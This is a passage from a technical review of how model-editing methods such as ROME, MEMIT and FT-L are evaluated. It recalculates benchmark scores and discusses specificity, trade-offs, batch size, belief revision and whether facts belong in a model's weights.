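On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scores 99.6 percent for efficacy and 67.7 for embedding stability. Liu, Chen and colleagues take this gap as a sign that conventional benchmarks overestimate the robustness of edits. But efficacy is a success rate and embedding stability is a cosine similarity, so the gap has no clear meaning. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether an answer changed, because two very similar internal states can still produce different top tokens.

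A more basic problem is that nobody knows what a noisy embedding represents. Suppose an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's native language to English. A noisy version of the prompt might act like a question about another French actress, in which case the answer should stay the same, or like a slightly garbled question about Darrieux, in which case it should change. EVK-Bench counts a changed answer as damage in either case, so an edit that holds up well under rewording could lose points for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues show in a two-dimensional projection that the noisy prompts occupy different regions from CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, but this doesn't establish that the noisy prompts correspond to facts.

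EVK-Edit, introduced with the benchmark, adds to AlphaEdit a penalty for changing the model's predictions on noisy prompts. The benchmark tests much the same thing, so EVK-Edit's lead of about one point in embedding stability is unsurprising. Its gain of 2.8 points in neighborhood score on Llama-3 is better evidence that the method helps, because those prompts contain no noise.

*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also goes beyond a fixed list of questions. It systematically varies the meaning of prompts and measures how much less certain the model becomes after an edit. Uncertainty rose consistently across the models, datasets and methods it tested, even after single edits. Like KL divergence, this measure can detect a change before the model's top answer changes, but it does not show whether a user would notice.

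## Weighing side effects and robustness against edit accuracy

No single score can show whether an edit is worth making, because a useless editing method can score perfectly on one measure. A method that leaves the model unchanged has perfect specificity, and one that makes the model answer every question with the new object has perfect efficacy.

Some real methods come close to these extremes. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, WISE had the best top-1 agreement, leaving the most probable next token unchanged on 97.7 percent of unrelated CounterFact prompts. But it raised efficacy only from 7.6 to 18.0 percent, and the paraphrase score only from 10.5 to 11.8.

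Meng and colleagues tested a version of MEND trained on CounterFact that edited accurately but also changed the model's predictions about related subjects. On GPT-2 XL, it had an efficacy of 100 and a paraphrase score of 97.0, but a neighborhood score of only 5.5. The harmonic mean of the three is 14.9, about half the unedited model's 30.5.

### ROME's lead, recalculated

On GPT-J, ROME's harmonic mean of 91.5 is far ahead of FT-L's 68.7. Both figures use the standard neighborhood prompts. With the edit sentence in front of those prompts, as in CounterFact+, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* reports neighborhood scores of 33 for ROME and 54 for FT-L. Putting these into the harmonic mean and leaving the other two scores as they were gives

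ROME: 3 / (1/99.9 + 1/99.1 + 1/33) = 59.5

FT-L: 3 / (1/99.6 + 1/47.9 + 1/54) = 60.7

ROME goes from leading by 23 points to trailing by about one. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-2 XL and the unedited models. The figures in the last column are calculated from the results of two studies, neither of which reports them.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood, standard | Harmonic mean | Neighborhood, CounterFact+ | Harmonic mean, recalculated |
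|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 | 63 | 22.9 |
| FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 54 | 60.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 | 33 | 59.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 52 | 28.6 |
| FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 38 | 52.7 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 14 | 32.7 |

Combining the two studies is reasonable because their standard neighborhood scores for the same model and method agree to within a point. Even so, the GPT-J result is best read as a tie. ROME would match FT-L if its CounterFact+ score were 34.1, and the uncertainty in FT-L's paraphrase score alone can move FT-L's total by a point in either direction. On GPT-2 XL, FT-L leads by 20 points, and ROME scores only 4 points above the unedited model.

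The ranking on GPT-J also depends on whether we correct for the prefix, which lowers even the unedited model's score. An edit with no side effects could reach a harmonic mean of at most 83.6 on that model. Dividing each CounterFact+ score by the unedited model's score removes this limit and puts ROME ahead again, 76.5 to 70.4. On GPT-2 XL, FT-L still leads after the same correction, 67.7 to 52.2.

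The ranking also depends on how the score is weighted. Two of the three parts of the harmonic mean measure whether the new fact took hold, and only one measures side effects. If specificity counts for half of the total instead of a third, FT-L leads ROME on GPT-J by 58.9 to 49.6 without the correction for the prefix. ROME's large lead therefore doesn't hold on the harder test, but these results don't establish that FT-L is the better method.

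Comparing FT-L with ROME applied to only some of the facts shows how much of FT-L's specificity comes from weak edits. On GPT-J, applying ROME to a random 36 percent of the facts and skipping the rest would give an average paraphrase score of 47.9, the same as FT-L's, and a CounterFact+ score of about 52, compared with FT-L's 54. On GPT-2 XL, applying ROME to a random third of the facts would match FT-L's paraphrase score and slightly exceed its CounterFact+ score (39 against 38). FT-L's real advantage over this alternative is its near-perfect efficacy on the exact wording of the edit.

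### Thresholds and trade-off curves

A tester can set a minimum for each score instead of averaging them. The next table applies both approaches to Liu and colleagues' results for 2,000 CounterFact edits made to Llama-3 in one batch. Top-1 agreement replaces the neighborhood score, and the harmonic means were calculated for this report from the other columns.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Top-1 agreement | Harmonic mean |
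|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 10.5 | 100 | 12.7 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 19.9 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 89.7 | 74.4 | 86.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 77.2 | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 91.6 | 62.4 | 81.0 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 92.3 | 61.2 | 80.5 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 51.5 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

If the minimums are 95 for efficacy, 80 for paraphrases and 70 for agreement, MEMIT and EMMET pass. RECT fails by 0.8 points on paraphrases, although it disturbs the model least of all the methods that reliably install the facts. Raising the agreement threshold to 75 excludes EMMET, which has the highest harmonic mean. Thresholds prevent high efficacy from making up for serious damage, but small changes in them can change which methods pass. They make most sense when they come from an actual requirement, such as the error rate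 acceptable in a particular product.

A trade-off curve plots paraphrase score against specificity, showing how much one falls as the other rises, and needs no weights or thresholds. In the table, EMMET's paraphrase score is 9.4 points higher than MEMIT's, but its agreement is 2.4 points lower. PMET scores another 2.6 points higher than EMMET on paraphrases but loses 13.2 points of agreement, which few users would accept. AlphaEdit isn't on the curve because RECT, MEMIT and EMMET all beat it on every measure in this single-batch test.

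Each row shows only one setting of its method. Varying a setting such as MEMIT's λ produces a curve for each method, and a fair comparison would use these curves to find which method preserves more at the same paraphrase score. The λ sweep by Liu and colleagues reports specificity but not the paraphrase scores needed for such a curve.

A curve also shows only the quantities on its axes. EMMET looks best here, but it ruined Llama-3's general abilities in the study by Park and colleagues.

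### Counting the answers an edit fixes and breaks

None of these methods takes into account how often people ask each kind of question. An edit is meant to change the answers to a few questions, while its side effects can reach any question the model receives. The net benefit over some period is

N · g · b − Σ Mⱼ · hⱼ · c

N is the number of questions about the edited fact, g is the share of them that the edit corrects, and b is the value of each corrected answer. Each group j contains Mⱼ other questions. The edit breaks a share hⱼ of these, and c is the value lost with each broken answer.

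This example uses invented rates. A model receives a million questions a month, of which 200 concern a fact it gets wrong and another 10,000 concern closely related subjects. A strong edit corrects more answers than a weak one but also does more damage. Every answer counts equally.

| Questions | Number a month | Strong edit | Weak edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the edited fact | 200 | 90% corrected: +180 | 50% corrected: +100 |
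| About close neighbors | 10,000 | 1% broken: −100 | 0.2% broken: −20 |
| About anything else | 989,800 | 0.02% broken: −198 | 0.004% broken: −40 |
| Net change in right answers | | −118 | +40 |

The strong edit does more harm than good, even though it would easily win on a benchmark, with 90 percent efficacy and 99 percent of neighbors intact. Most of the harm comes from a side effect so rare that an ordinary test would miss it. If the edit breaks no answers in a test of 2,000 random questions, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is still about 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent, and at that rate it would break nearly 1,500 answers a month. Ruling out a rate of 0.02 percent would take about 15,000 questions without a failure.

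Weighting the answers differently can reverse the result. If the edited fact is a drug dose and each corrected answer counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the strong edit gains 1,502 units and the weak one gains 940.

The calculation also shows why a neighborhood score doesn't apply to all of a model's traffic. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts concern the subjects most at risk, and the failures that CounterFact+ detects arise when the edited fact has just come up in the text. If each of the 200 users who ask about the edited fact goes on to ask three questions as vulnerable to the edit as those in CounterFact+, and answers break at a rate equal to ROME's 30-point loss on GPT-J, the edit ruins 180 of the 600 follow-up answers, as many as the strong edit corrects. Real follow-up questions are probably less vulnerable, since most don't ask for the same property of a similar subject.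 Only data on actual conversations could show how often they do.

### How scoring and batch size change the ranking

All these calculations assume the scores are stable. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) tested that assumption with four methods on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL: MEMIT, LoRA, an in-context method that puts all the new facts before the question, and a retrieval method that puts only the four most similar facts there. The study took 2,048 examples from each of zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits and scored the same edits in several ways. The table gives accuracy in percent for CounterFact on GPT-J, with 16 edits per batch.

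| Scoring | Unedited | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More probable of two objects | 61.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Tokens matched under teacher forcing | 9.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| Answer appears in generated text | 20.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |

The usual scoring for CounterFact, which compares two probabilities, favors MEMIT. MEMIT ranks first of the four methods on that test but last under teacher forcing. Pohl and colleagues write that it also comes last on generated text, but in their tables LoRA scores lower there on both models.

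These accuracies pool questions that should get a new answer with questions whose answer should stay the same, which is a poor way to combine efficacy and specificity. When Pohl and colleagues searched the generated text for the answer on RippleEdits, the unedited model had the highest accuracy for both GPT-J (54.3 percent) and GPT-2 XL (56.2 percent).

Searching generated text for the expected answer also has faults. In one case, the expected answer to where Alcide De Gasperi worked was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, and the search counted this as correct only because the text later gave Rome as his birthplace. In a check of 200 examples, the search agreed with human raters on 88 to 92 percent at 24 generated tokens, depending on the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter language model acting as judge agreed slightly more often (90 to 96 percent), but a 7-billion-parameter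 judge agreed on only 63 to 76 percent, so replacing the search with a language model helps only if the judge is good enough.

The number of edits in a batch also changes the ranking. The next table gives results for GPT-J. Perplexity, where lower is better, is measured on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| | 1 edit | 16 edits | 64 edits | 512 edits | 2,048 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
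| MQuAKE accuracy, in-context | 37.7 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Retrieval | 36.7 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 14.8 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| LAMBADA perplexity, in-context | 4.42 | 4.93 | 4.80 | 5.49 | 5.42 |
| Retrieval | 4.43 | 4.82 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.67 |
| MEMIT | 4.10 | 4.11 | 4.12 | 4.22 | 4.40 |

The in-context method answers more than twice as many MQuAKE questions correctly as MEMIT after one edit, but MEMIT is ahead after 2,048. This is partly because the edited facts no longer fit in the model's context window, and the in-context method drops the excess. A comparison at a single batch size can therefore favor either method, depending on the size chosen.

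The LAMBADA results suggest that adding facts to the prompt can have side effects even though it leaves the weights unchanged. One irrelevant fact in the prompt raises the unedited model's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.42, slightly more than 2,048 MEMIT edits do. The experiment is harsh on both prompt-based methods because they add facts to every passage, relevant or not. A system that added a fact only when the question required it would do less damage, but it would have to recognize such questions reliably.

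Pohl and colleagues' results show that a published ranking may not hold under another scoring method or batch size. They don't establish a general ranking of the four methods, because both models are old and small, and because they tuned LoRA for batches of 16, which puts it at a disadvantage at other batch sizes.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A more basic objection is that some tests have no right answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing a model amounts to belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Several of the twelve open problems they list concern what should follow from an edit.

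If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. No accepted theory determines which is most likely. Simple edits can raise the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places. With stranger edits, such as one saying that the Moon is made of cheese, we can't even list the possibilities. We would have to decide, for example, whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock.

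Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different assumptions. Similarly, a surprising answer after an edit may be a reasonable inference from the model's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on editing that checked for this. They also point out that some benchmark facts are imprecise. In CounterFact, for example, "actor" is the only correct answer for Tom Hanks's profession, but a web search lists 13 professions for him.

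The objection is serious, but it applies to some tests more than others. Paraphrase tests are safe from it because the correct answer is the edited fact itself. Neighborhood prompts and CounterFact+ are nearly as safe, since Danielle Darrieux's native language, for example, has no bearing on Montesquieu's. The objection applies more to tests of related facts, such as the RippleEdits question of whether a new sibling for Prince also implies a new mother. Failures on those tests should count for less unless the consequence follows from a definition or from a fact that the edit clearly leaves in place.

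Hase and colleagues offer a partial solution, a small artificial world in which the right answer is known. They wrote rules that make one property likely given another. For example, someone who attended a particular architecture school is probably an architect. They generated text from these rules and Wikidata names, trained a language model on it from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have.

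Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of people in this world are architects, but 80 percent of the school's graduates are. An edit that makes someone a graduate should raise the model's probability that she is an architect from 10 to 80 percent. If the probability doesn't change, the edit has failed to spread, but a rise to 100 percent means it has spread too far. Most benchmarks would count the rise to 100 percent as a success.

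In this world, the edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones, so ambiguous questions don't fully explain why edits spread poorly to related facts. But this model was trained only on short artificial sentences. Models trained on ordinary text may handle edits differently, so their errors may be larger or smaller.

Hase and colleagues also question whether the editing method is always the cause of a failure. The model may be generally inconsistent, or it may imitate many writers with different beliefs instead of holding one set of its own. Testing the unedited model on comparable facts helps separate the method's faults from the model's, but it can't show which of these two weaknesses in the model is responsible.

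### Installing falsehoods and correcting errors

Most benchmarks test edits that change a model's true answers to false ones, but most users want to correct false answers. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that teaching a model a falsehood is easier than correcting its mistake. If so, efficacy scores from these counterfactual edits overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

The counterfactual design still has an advantage, because a false answer must come from the edit. Testing error correction requires a different test set for each model, and as models improve, their remaining errors concern harder questions that fewer people can check. Hase and colleagues suggest using events that happened after a model's training data ends. These edits would be true and the model couldn't already know them, but they may not resemble correcting an old misunderstanding. QAEdit and HalluEditBench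 come closer to testing such corrections because they start from questions a model has answered wrongly.

### Whether weights are the right place for facts

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, object to the purpose of editing rather than to the way researchers test it. They argue that direct editing can't be a systematic remedy for factual errors. Retrieval systems store facts separately from the model's ability to use language and draw inferences, and attribution methods tie each statement to a source that a reader can check. Editing does neither, and they worry that it encourages people to trust models as sources of fact. They see value in editing for explaining how models work, but want applications to avoid depending on it.

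The damage from long runs of edits supports much of this case. A database can take its ten-thousandth correction as easily as its first.

*Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* is less persuasive if it implies that storing facts outside the model solves the problem. The model still has to identify when a stored fact is relevant, use it instead of what it learned in training, and reason from it, and MeLLo and the in-context methods often failed at one of these steps. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, which introduced SERAC, proposed a separate memory as a compromise, because existing editors did not reliably determine which questions an edit should affect and often failed after many edits. SERAC also gets some questions wrong in this way, but its mistakes are easier to undo because deleting a stored edit restores the old behavior.

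Some developers of weight editing share part of this skepticism. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. They warn that even after a successful edit, the model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false, and they advise against using language models as authoritative sources in critical settings. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) presents editing more favorably, because it allows people to correct a model once they discover a problem. Both papers also note that the same techniques could insert misinformation. High specificity would also help an attacker, since a false fact with few side effects is harder to notice.

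### The case for small, checked batches

The best defense of weight editing is that some errors are urgent and some models have to run without a database or a long prompt. In those cases, a maintainer could install a few corrections, test the edited model, and go back to the saved original if anything looks wrong.

The measurements by Pohl and colleagues support this up to a point. After 64 MEMIT edits in one batch, GPT-J's LAMBADA accuracy fell from 68.3 to 68.1 percent, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, stayed at 49.5 percent. Even 2,048 edits in one batch lowered these scores only to 66.8 and 48.9 percent. Neither test includes questions about subjects close to the edited ones or prompts that begin with an edited fact, so the results rule out a general collapse but not the failures seen on CounterFact+.

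Small batches are safe only if they don't accumulate, since later MEMIT batches erased much of the first batch's edits in the test by Yang and colleagues. A maintainer could avoid this by keeping the original weights and applying every correction to them in one batch at each update. The drawbacks would grow with the list of corrections, and eventually a new round of training or a retrieval system would be the better choice.

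A tester can detect a collapsed model immediately but needs many questions to rule out rare damage, as the invented example shows. The checks should therefore concentrate on the areas where failures are most likely: other names for the subject, its other properties, its neighbors, and unrelated questions asked after the subject has been mentioned. If the edited model passes these checks and the correction matters enough, a small risk of unseen damage may be acceptable.

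### Which scores matter for which purpose

For someone correcting one serious error, the most important test is whether the model generates the right answer when users choose their own wordings and names. Teacher-forced scores and comparisons of two probabilities are poor substitutes. The next most important test is whether the model still answers correctly about the subject's other properties and handles follow-up questions in the same conversation, because people who ask about the corrected fact are the most exposed to these side effects. Results after thousands of edits matter little for a single correction. Efficacy should count for more when the old answer can do more harm.

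A single-edit score is almost useless for predicting how a model will perform under regular updates, such as weekly corrections, so the test should follow the planned schedule, with the same number of edits and the same batches. At the end, it should measure how many of the earliest edits survive, along with the model's general abilities and refusals. Related facts matter more here than for a single correction, since a model that names the new prime minister but gives the old one's spouse as the new one's is still out of date. The test should also include a retrieval system with the same facts, because that is the realistic alternative to editing.

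Much of the damage that would rule out practical use is acceptable in research on where models store facts, because there an edit is an experiment. Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with generalization peaking at the 18th layer. This matched the region where restoring the model's internal states had the strongest effect on its recall of facts. The evidence came from this pattern across layers. A high efficacy score alone would have shown little, since fine-tuning reaches 100 percent without locating anything.

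Specificity still matters for this purpose because it helps show whether an edit reached the place where the model stores a fact. If the edited fact appears whenever its subject comes up, and with a far higher probability than an ordinary fact, the edit may have found a place that can only override the answer. CounterFact+ and questions about the subject's other properties test for this directly. Testing a fact in reverse also helps, because Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. Needing a second edit is inconvenient for a practical user, but for a researcher it is a finding about how the model stores facts.
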